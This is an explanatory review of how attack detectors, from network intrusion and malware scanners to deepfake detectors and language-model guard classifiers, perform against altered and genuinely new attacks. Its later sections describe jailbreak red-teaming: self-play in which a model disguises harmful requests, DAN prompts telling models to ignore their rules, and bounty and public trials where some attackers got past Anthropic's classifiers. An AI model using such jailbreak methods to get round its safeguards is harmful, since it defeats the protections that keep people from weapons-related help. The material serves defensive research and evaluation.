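Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks to test novelty, and left out whole attack families only to check that the altered attacks behaved like new ones. They did not, and the study became about that difference.

The data came from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of network traffic. Zaro removed about 385,000 records, nearly all of them exact duplicates, which left 1.7 million. Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost, a convolutional neural network and a transformer on 82 features, and allowed the alterations to change 42 of them. Under the main limit, an attacker could roughly double the value of a typical feature. Zaro set every threshold for a 1% false-positive rate and ran each experiment five times with different random samples.

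The table gives average detection rates. The column for altered attacks shows the lowest rate that any search method achieved within the main limit. The blends are numerical mixtures of attacks from two known families.

| Detector | Known attacks | Altered attacks | Blends | Families left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 94.8% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 40.2% |
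| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 70.6% | 22.8% |

Using detection rates on altered attacks to predict detection of new attack families would have given estimates 24 to 72 percentage points too high. For the random forest and XGBoost, testing on altered attacks added almost no information beyond the ordinary test on known attacks.

Testing on altered attacks was also a poor guide to which detector to choose. The random forest and XGBoost tied on altered attacks but differed widely on unseen families. The transformer beat the convolutional network on altered attacks but did slightly worse on unseen families. The two tree-based models did better than the neural networks on both tests, but with only four detectors, this agreement in ranking could easily be chance.

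The results for individual families show how much detection depends on an attack's resemblance to the training data. Every detector caught all the distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target from many computers, even when that family was missing from training. Zaro suggests this is because they resemble ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which were still in the training data. When ordinary denial-of-service attacks were left out instead, the neural networks caught only 4% of them, while XGBoost and the random forest caught at least 98%.

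Whether a model detected a new family could also depend on which training records happened to be sampled. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three. A team that left out each family only once could therefore get a misleading result.

### Checks on the comparison

The search may have been too weak to find the best disguises, so Zaro used an exact method on samples of attacks against the two tree-based models. It proved that at least 99.8% of the sampled attacks had no successful disguise within the main limit. There is no such proof for the neural networks, so their scores on altered attacks may be too high.

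Between 74% and 93% of the altered records were also impossible because they broke simple arithmetic rules, such as the rule that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. When Zaro enforced those rules throughout the search, the gaps were still 24 to 70 points.

Other checks changed the size of the gap but not its direction:

- **Equal weight for each family:** The main score for altered attacks pools all records, so large families dominate it. Averaging by family gives gaps of 23 to 66 points.
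- **Earlier traffic for training, later traffic for testing:** The gaps were 29 points for the random forest, 61 for XGBoost and 62 for the convolutional network. Zaro did not run the transformer.
- **A second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018:** The same three detectors had gaps of 16.5, 28 and 68 points over three runs. XGBoost caught 71% of attacks from unseen families, far more than the 40% on the first dataset.

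Zaro also tried two anomaly detectors that learned only from benign traffic, so every attack family was new to them. On average, one caught 10.5% of attacks and the other 4.6%, even though their AUCs were about 0.88 and 0.90. Benign traffic includes many odd connections, and few attacks looked stranger than 99% of it. Replacing a classifier with an anomaly detector would therefore have made detection worse.

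The study covers two benchmarks with the same six attack families, and it alters traffic records rather than real packets. Two of the families are small, with 221 and 32 test records per run, but the gaps are still 24 to 66 points when these families are left out of the averages. XGBoost's results differ widely between the datasets, so the size of the gap is not a reliable correction factor elsewhere. Zaro did not test whether training on altered attacks would narrow the gap.

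### What adversarial training optimises

Adversarial training puts the search for disguises inside the training procedure. At each step, a program alters some of the training items to fool the current model, and the model then trains on the altered items with their correct labels. For a model with settings θ, the aim is to minimise the average of

λ × (largest loss over the allowed versions of an item) + (1 − λ) × (loss on the original item).

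The loss measures error, and λ, often set to 0.5, controls how much weight the altered versions get. The procedure improves the model on the allowed versions of known attacks. If a new attack lies outside that set, the formula does not require the model to detect it, so any benefit has to come from what the new attack shares with the known ones.

### Measuring transfer to unforeseen distortions

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured this kind of transfer for image classifiers. They trained models on one type of distortion and tested them on others, including warping and artificial snow and fog. Their score, unforeseen attack robustness (UAR), compares a model with one that trained on the test distortion itself:

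UAR is 100 times the sum of the model's accuracies at six sizes of a distortion, divided by the sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training on that distortion.

If a model averages 30% accuracy on distorted images, and models trained for that distortion average 60%, its UAR is 50. This comparison accounts for some distortions being harder than others. Testing six distortion sizes also matters because too narrow a range can reverse the conclusions, according to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), which announced the measure.

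The table shows models trained on distortions that could change each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by up to a set amount.

| Largest change in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | UAR on the same type | Average UAR on six other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

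Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. Their figures are a little more encouraging, since moderate training tripled the average score on distortions not used in training. Harder training raised the score on the distortion used in training but lowered it on the others. Lower accuracy on all images explains part of that decline, but the score on other distortions fell by a quarter between the second and last rows, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only a sixth. A team that tested only the distortion used in training would have chosen a model that was worse on the others.

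These models identified everyday objects, so the results are only indirect evidence about security models. Later research on images suggests the problem remains. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) says researchers know little about which other attacks a given defence will handle. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from several approaches, including training on multiple types of attack, as limited. Another option, studied in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), is to keep updating a defended model as new types of attack appear. Like retraining a malware detector, this helps only after someone has identified the new type.

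*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares adversarially trained models with models that clean up an image before classifying it. The adversarially trained models did better against new ways of searching for the same type of distortion, but worse against new types of distortion.

### Malware detectors trained on altered files

A test on the same alterations used in training can't show whether a malware detector has learned anything more general. *Phantomware* makes this criticism of an earlier detector called EXE-scanner, whose developers generated the training and test files with the same attacks.

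Lucas, Pai and colleagues tested transfer directly in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*. They altered Windows programs in three ways that don't change what the programs do: moving code within the file, replacing instructions with equivalents, and adding data that never runs. They trained MalConv on one type of alteration or on all three. The table shows how often each type let malware escape detection, with thresholds set for a 0.1% false-positive rate. The row for moved code averages four versions of the training.

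| Alterations in training | Moved code | Replaced instructions | Added data | Detection of unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Moved code | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

Training on moved code helped against all three, but much less against added data than against the other two. Transfer in other directions was also uneven. Training on replaced instructions gave little protection against moved code, which still succeeded at least 76% of the time.

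The model trained on all three types of alteration was trained on the same number of altered files as the others, split equally among the types, so its good results came from variety rather than volume. However, it detected less unaltered malware than the model trained on moved code. Random alterations were much less useful for training than ones chosen to fool the model. Training on randomly moved code reduced the success rate of the code-moving attack from 90% to 78%, while training on code moved to fool the model reduced it to 13%.

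Lucas and colleagues then tried a separate set of alterations on 100 malicious files. The model trained on all three types detected 49% of the altered files, compared with 23% for the original model. The training did transfer, but some of the new alterations also added material to the file, so they were not entirely unfamiliar. The team didn't run this test on the models trained on a single type, so the result doesn't show whether training on three types transferred better than training on one.

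Training on altered features protects less well against attacks that change real files. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tests a detector that converts each program into an image and updates itself every month. An image attack slightly changes all the values in the image, while a program attack changes the program itself but keeps it working. Without a defence, the image attack fooled the detector every time and the program attack 13% of the time. Training on altered images reduced the image attack's success rate to as little as 12% for the stronger version of that attack, but left the program attack's rate between 10% and 15%. Training on altered programs reduced the program attack's rate to about 5% but left the image attack's at 100%.

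This agrees with *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), which found that training on feature changes protected poorly against real changes to programs, and that training on one kind of real change helped against some others but not all. A security team should therefore ask whether a robustness score comes from altered feature values or from working attacks. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) observes that most proposed defences work on features or ignore the limits that real programs impose.

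### Language models that train against their own attacks

Attackers who write prompts face fewer technical limits, because almost any text is a valid input. Training on a fixed collection of prompts can leave many gaps. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let the attacks change during training. One language model plays both attacker and defender. It rewrites harmful requests to disguise them and harmless ones to look suspicious, then answers the rewritten requests. A separate guard model judges the exchange, and both roles learn from the result. The defender loses points for refusing harmless requests, so it can't win by refusing everything.

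This teaches the language model itself what to refuse, instead of training a guard model. Liu and colleagues also cite DuoGuard, which applies a similar idea to a safety classifier by training it alongside an attack generator.

A theorem supports the method. It describes an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, and assumes that the defender can always refuse and score zero. If some prompt still led to a harmful answer, which scores below zero, the attacker would use that prompt and the defender would do better to refuse. No such prompt can therefore exist at equilibrium. But the judge determines what counts as harmful, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks that the judge misses. Real training may also stop well short of equilibrium.

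To see whether attacks that change helped, the team compared self-play with training the defender on fixed attacks. Both methods included extra training on ordinary conversations. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest attacks that succeeded | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
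| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN attacks that succeeded | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |

Self-play did better than fixed attacks on three of the four attack collections. The largest difference was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the requests that the attacker rewrote during training, so it isn't a clean test of new attacks. Self-play had no advantage on DAN, a collection of prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules. The model trained with self-play also refused more of the harmless requests in the last row, which may account for some of its success against attacks. A comparison at equal refusal rates on harmless requests would show how much.

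The team also tried three automated attack methods that were not part of the training. Against the same model, the success rates of two single-message methods fell from 22% to 11% and from 17% to 10.5%. The third method spreads an attack over several messages, whereas the training game had only one message and one reply. Its success rate fell from 76% to 66%, so most of these attacks still worked. For all three methods, the published results compare the trained model only with the original, so it is unclear whether training on fixed attacks would have done as well.

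Self-play produced more varied attacks. When the attacker trained against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, but under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Even so, the self-play attacks were only about as varied as an equal mix of five of the 35 listed tactics. An attacker that keeps adapting can still miss many kinds of attack.

### When an altered attack is a fair stand-in

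Altered attacks are a fair test of whether a detector will recognise a known attack after its author has disguised it. Malware developers do much the same when they edit a program until scanners stop flagging it. The test is most realistic when the altered attacks still work and the alterations resemble those that attackers use. If the detector was trained on altered attacks, the test should also include types of alteration that were not in its training data.

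A new attack family can differ from known ones in ways that a perturbation test doesn't allow. Zaro's alterations left 40 of the 82 features untouched, including those that describe the victim's replies. Zaro suggests that the tree-based models resisted the alterations because they relied on these features, but it didn't test this. A different kind of attack may draw different replies, and a detector that relies on the old replies could miss it.

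In the drift-adaptive malware experiment, 27% to 50% of the malware families in each month's data had not appeared the month before. Without adversarial training, the detector caught an average of 70.3% of the following month's unaltered malware. None of the eight adversarially trained versions did better at the same target false-positive rates, and one caught only 31%. The results combine new and old families, but they give no sign that making the detector resistant to altered malware helped it detect new malware.

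Some new attacks fall between the two cases, such as a ransomware family built from another family's leaked code. A perturbation test may be informative about these, but a team can't know in advance how much of the next family will come from existing ones.

A detector that misses known attacks after modest, realistic changes needs work whatever its score on unseen attack families, because attackers can use those changes immediately. A good score on altered attacks, however, doesn't show how well the detector handles unseen families. Zaro therefore recommends reporting the two scores separately, since leaving out each family takes only a few extra training runs.

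## Evidence from deployed systems and live attack trials

Evidence from deployment and live trials is more realistic than evidence from laboratory tests because a deployed model faces new attacks, unfamiliar computers and changed benign activity at once, and some attackers are trying to beat that particular model. In a laboratory test, researchers choose what will be new to the model, such as which malware families to leave out of training or how far to alter a known attack. That control makes results easier to trace to one cause than they are in deployment or live trials. Much of the evidence from deployment and live trials also comes from companies reporting on their own products.

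### From the sandbox to real computers

A sandbox is an isolated machine in which analysts run suspicious programs and record what the programs do. Most research on behavioural malware detection uses sandbox recordings for both training and testing. But an antivirus product has to judge a program by what it does on a customer's computer, because running it in a sandbox first would take too long. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this difference matters.

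They obtained about a million recordings that an antivirus vendor had made on customers' Windows computers in over 100 countries between January and July 2018. The recordings cover about 26,000 programs, only 900 of them malicious. The vendor's earlier checks had given no clear verdict on any of the 26,000. They also collected recordings from two commercial sandboxes, Tencent's and VirusTotal's. They trained models on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on programs first seen later.

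The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate for the best of three model types. In each row, the team picked the model versions that did best in the environment that supplied the training data.

| Training recordings | Tested on Tencent's sandbox | Tested on VirusTotal's sandbox | Tested on real computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's sandbox | 95.0% | 60.7% | 11.2% |
| VirusTotal's sandbox | 17.6% | 92.6% | 7.5% |
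| Real computers | – | – | 49.5% |

Testing on the other sandbox gave a better estimate than testing on the same one, but it was still unreliable. A developer who trained on Tencent's recordings and tested on VirusTotal's would have expected to catch 61% of malware, over five times the true figure.

The team also used the unfamiliar sandbox to choose between the many versions of its models that it had trained with different settings. Picking the versions that did best on that sandbox raised detection on real computers from 11.2% to 13.9% for models trained on Tencent's recordings, and from 7.5% to 14.2% for those trained on VirusTotal's. Across three types of model and two training sandboxes, this method helped in five of six cases. This is direct evidence that acting on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test can improve detection at a fixed false-positive rate, although the models still missed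 most of the malware.

Kaya and colleagues' headline figure for sandbox training is about 17% because they chose versions by their results on the real-computer test set, which no developer could do in advance. The 49.5% figure has the same flaw, and they also set thresholds on the test programs, so real performance would probably be somewhat lower. They had only about 400 malicious programs for testing and no separate set for choosing versions, and they averaged the best 20 versions to reduce the effect of luck.

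### What caused the fall, and what reversed some of it

Part of the fall came from harder programs, because antivirus products stop easy malware before it reaches a behavioural detector. When the team matched the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to the mix on real computers, detection fell from 93% to 63%. The remaining fall, to 17%, came mostly from the change of environment, unless the programs on real computers were also harder in ways that the family mix doesn't capture.

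The models had learned shortcuts from the sandbox data. For example, a file name linked to the Sogou web browser appeared in 9% of the programs that Tencent's sandbox recorded before April 2018, and all of them were malicious. On real computers, no program with that file name was malicious. Some malware also stops when it detects a sandbox, so the models learned to treat very short recordings as suspicious, but on real computers short recordings were no more likely than other recordings to come from malware.

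Adding a second sandbox barely helped, and detection reached 17.5% at most. The two sandboxes resembled each other more than they resembled customers' computers. On a measure of difference, recordings of the WannaCry ransomware scored 0.28 between the two sandboxes but 0.67 between Tencent's sandbox and real computers. This agrees with the theory that a new source helps when it brings the training data closer to the target.

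Giving every malware family equal weight lowered detection from 16.7% to 15.9%. Dambra and colleagues had found that training on a balanced set helped detectors catch more malware from unseen families, but their test had no benign files and didn't move to a new environment. Kaya and colleagues blame the drop on the large number of families, over 600, and on unreliable family labels. Matching the training data to the mix of families found on real computers raised detection to 20%. A developer might therefore gain more from finding out which families are in circulation than from covering all known families equally.

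Recordings from real computers made by far the largest difference. About 500 malicious programs recorded on them gave roughly three times the detection of the 46,400 from Tencent's sandbox. Additional recordings of each program also helped. Detection rose from 43.0% with one recording to 49.5% with up to four, usually from different computers, but going up to 16 added only 0.4 points. The extra recordings increased both volume and variety, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

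The team also trained models to give similar results for the same program in different environments. Together with other corrections, this raised detection to 22% for models trained on sandbox data and 52% for models trained on data from real computers. More data might raise the 52% further, since detection was still rising when the team had used all its programs.

These rates apply only to the malware that earlier checks miss. If those checks stop 95% of malware and the behavioural detector catches half the rest, the product stops 97.5% overall. The data are from 2018 and a single vendor, so the exact figures may not hold for current products. But the study shows that a detector can score very well in one laboratory environment and very poorly on customers' machines.

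### Antivirus products frozen in time

Testing laboratories have used a simpler method to find out how finished products handle later malware:

1. Install the product as it was on a chosen date.
2. Block all updates and, usually, the internet connection.
3. Collect malware that first appeared after that date.
4. Expose the product to it and count how many attacks the product stops.
5. Check separately how many legitimate programs the product blocks.

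The test covers the whole product, which may include hand-written rules as well as machine learning. Its results therefore reflect what a customer would have received more than how any one model performed.

In *Retrospective testing*, Marx reports that marketing staff claimed their scanners could detect up to 95% of new viruses without an update. Marx thought 15% to 55% was more realistic for most scanners and began collecting old updates to find out.

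In its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), AV-Comparatives froze 12 products on 3 March 2015 and exposed them to 1,463 malicious files that appeared shortly afterwards. If a product didn't recognise a file, the testers ran the file to see whether the product would block its behaviour. A product got half credit when it left the decision to the user.

The share of malware stopped ranged from 47% for ThreatTrack to 99% for Bitdefender. Higher detection didn't come simply from flagging more files. In a separate test on clean files, Bitdefender raised nine false alarms and ThreatTrack raised 50. ESET, which had stopped 86% of the malware, raised only one, while Avast, which had stopped 67%, raised 77.

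These results cover the products' first exposure to new files. AV-Comparatives chose prevalent malware, and many of the files may have been new versions of families that the products already knew. A score of 99% so soon after the freeze doesn't show whether a product would catch a new family or how quickly its protection would decline.

A much longer test had even better results. In *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), the British laboratory SE Labs ran a May 2015 model from CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product based on machine learning, against 45 threats that appeared 11 to 33 months later (25 months on average). The product stopped 43 of them.

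The 43 successes amount to far fewer independent ones, because the threats were five versions each of nine famous families, such as WannaCry and Bad Rabbit, and Petya, NotPetya and GoldenEye are related to each other. Famous attacks also aren't a random sample of later malware. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the Android research, in which Drebin's detection averaged only 48% over two years.

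SE Labs repeated the attacks with three newer models, the latest from April 2017, and got similar results. The product may have aged very well, or the chosen threats may have been too easy to reveal ageing, since a product that already stops 43 of 45 has almost no room to improve.

The false-alarm test covered only 50 popular applications, 50 websites and the files already on the computer. The product quarantined one application, but SE Labs did not count this as a false alarm because the application came bundled with potentially unwanted code. A product that blocks none of 50 applications could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 6% for such applications.

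### Who paid for the tests and what became of them

Cylance sponsored the 2018 test and chose the models. SE Labs selected the threats, kept them from Cylance until it had verified them, and says it dropped no unfavourable results for the featured model. These precautions make interference with the scores less likely, but they don't remove the effect of a company choosing which product to submit to which test, since a company that expected its model to do badly would have had little reason to pay for a test like this.

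AV-Comparatives' *Funding* lists the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol and universities among the firm's sources of money. Vendors don't pay to enter its public tests, but they can pay for detailed feedback and the right to use its logos. AV-Comparatives' *Fee structure* states that the fees do not influence results. Entry to the frozen-product test was optional, which may matter more than the fees because vendors with weak products could stay out.

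*VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009) describes a similar series begun by Virus Bulletin, a security publication that also certifies antivirus products. The series, called Reactive and Proactive (RAP), measured how well products kept up with new malware and how well they detected malware in advance. Under Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures*, each vendor could enter one desktop product for free but had to pay for additional products and for server tests.

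Neither regular series still runs. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 methodology* announced the end of the RAP test, saying it had gradually become less relevant. Its replacement, the Diversity Test, uses 750 to 1,000 samples from a wide pool of threats. It measures how much malware a product covers, and a product can do well by recognising varied malware that its developers have already seen.

AV-Comparatives' *Archive of AV-C Tests/Reviews 2004-2024* lists its behavioural and heuristic tests as discontinued, because they attract less interest or partly overlap with other tests. The firm may still run one on commission. It also tests products on computers with no internet connection, most recently for its *Operational Technology Protection Certification 2026* (2026), which is for factories, power plants and similar sites. However, a frozen-product test also requires malware newer than the product's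 last update.

One objection to frozen-product tests is that they unrealistically block modern products from looking up suspicious files on the vendor's servers. AV-Comparatives replied in its 2015 test that these lookups still mostly relied on lists of known malware, and that some took weeks to cover all the test files. This was a reasonable answer at the time, but vendors can now run larger models on their servers. A fair test of a current product would need to freeze those models too, which an outside laboratory can't do without the vendor's help.

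### Deepfakes from real circulation

Deepfake detectors have a similar gap between laboratory and real-world performance. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected about 45 hours of video, 56 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. The material, in 52 languages, came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a detection service.

The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Halving an AUC that starts near 1 leaves a detector close to chance. Commercial detectors and open-source detectors further trained on the new material did better, but both still did worse than human forensic analysts.

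*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports low detection rates, which suggest that the problem has persisted. These rates are easier for an operator to use because the paper reports them with a 1% false-positive rate.

These collections change several things at once. The fakes come from newer generators, social networks have compressed the files, people have edited or re-recorded them, and the real material is different. Detectors do badly on the combination, but the results don't show which change hurts performance most. It is also unclear why further training helped, because the added material was both more varied and more like the test material.

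How the material is collected may also distort the results. Users tend to submit items they already suspect, so the real ones probably look unusually fake. Fakes that nobody questions never enter the collection, and analysts label the ones that fool them as real. A benchmark of circulating deepfakes can therefore miss the most successful ones.

### A guard model built from written rules

Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, has combined both precautions in a system that it also tested against paid attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guard models that screen requests and answers for content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions on a subject, because someone attempting a long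 technical process would need many such answers.

The researchers built the guard models in stages:

1. They wrote rules, which they call a constitution, listing harmful and harmless categories of content.
2. A language model generated requests and answers for every category.
3. Software made the examples more varied, for instance by translating and rewording them.
4. The team added a large pool of ordinary harmless text.
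5. It trained one classifier to check what users send and another to check Claude's answer as it appears, so that the system can stop an answer partway through.

When a new threat appears, developers can add a category to the rules and generate training data for it, which could be much quicker than waiting to collect real attacks. This approach helps only with threats that somebody has thought to describe.

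### Whether the variety helped

The researchers trained classifiers with different numbers of alteration methods, using a quarter of the full training data. Detection at a fixed false-positive rate generally rose with the number of methods. This is fairly good evidence that diversity helps, since the amount of data appears to have stayed the same. In separate experiments, more training data and larger classifiers also helped.

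Adding varied examples from the harmless categories improved detection by over 40% compared with using only the pool of ordinary harmless text. Sharma and colleagues think these examples helped the classifiers learn the boundary between harmful and harmless text. The examples covered everyday chemistry, unrelated harmless subjects, and crimes that did not involve chemical weapons and that these classifiers were not supposed to flag. Leaving out any of the three groups made the classifiers worse, although it also reduced the amount of data.

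Akhi's prompt detector, which had no such examples for disguised text, came to flag nearly all of it, harmless or not.

More varied data wasn't always better. Attacks generated by a language model improved an early version of the classifiers, but the team left them out of a later version because the same process produced supposedly harmless examples that were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels less reliable.

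### The bounty programme

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype by trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and self-reports that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The company offered up to $15,000 for a successful report and paid $95,000 in total.

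An answer needed at least half the detail that a version of Claude without safety training would give to count as a success. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required similar detail instead of half, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

The prototype achieved this by being so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. Motivated people could not find a universal jailbreak for it in the time they had, but this doesn't show how they would have done against a system with a reasonable false-positive rate.

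Anthropic then tried some of the participants' prompts on different systems. About 16% worked on a version of Claude without safety training, and about 14% on one with ordinary safety training. Adding the classifier for requests cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The figures without classifiers are low partly because participants had written the prompts to get past the classifiers, often by changing the questions.

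### An improved version and attacks absent from training

For a later version that covered only chemical weapons, the team built a set of attacks that included 5,681 attempts using methods that had not been used to alter the training data. With only Claude's ordinary safety training, 86% of held-out attacks succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% when the classifiers were added.

The classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased the running cost by 23.7%. They interfered more with harmless questions near the forbidden subject, blocking another 3.4% of users' chemistry-related conversations and wrongly flagging 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. An average over all traffic can therefore hide a high false-positive rate for the people whose work most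 resembles an attack.

The fall from 86% to under 5% probably overstates performance on wholly new attacks. The team chose the thresholds that best detected the attacks in its collection, within limits on false positives, but a real developer could not tune thresholds on future attacks. The held-out methods were new to the classifier that checks requests, but the answers they produced may have been familiar to the classifier that checks answers, which did better on the held-out attacks than on the others.

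### The public trial and the successor

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public and set eight questions. The company reported that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the trial. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

The public trial's result is compatible with the bounty programme's. None of the programme's 183 participants succeeded, but the true success rate among similar people could still be as high as about 1.6%. In the public trial, four of 339 people succeeded, or 1.2%. The two trials used different questions and rules, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a universal jailbreak can exist even if thousands of hours of testing don't find one, and a single person who finds one can share it.

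Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The new system judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In about 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The lower refusal rate makes this result more useful than the prototype's, although attackers spent less time testing the new system.

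Other defences have done worse against attackers who adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated twelve published defences, most of which had originally appeared to stop nearly all attacks. An adaptive trial is more demanding than a test on a fixed set of attacks, but the result still depends on who takes part, how long they have, what they can earn and what counts as success. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that participants might have found stronger attacks with greater incentives.

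Anthropic also designed the rules, graded the answers and published the results. Its account is more credible because it disclosed the 44% refusal rate and the successful public attacks, but outsiders can't repeat the tests on the original systems or inspect the traffic. In daily use, the company can sample refused conversations and judge which were harmless. Missed attacks are harder to count because, if no alarm is triggered, a successful attack looks the same in the logs as a harmless conversation.

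Sharma and colleagues expect further testing to expose new weaknesses, and they recommend using other defences alongside the classifiers, such as monitoring for new jailbreaks and patching them quickly. Patching comes too late to stop the first attack of a new kind, so catching that attack still depends on what the classifiers learned from their original training data.
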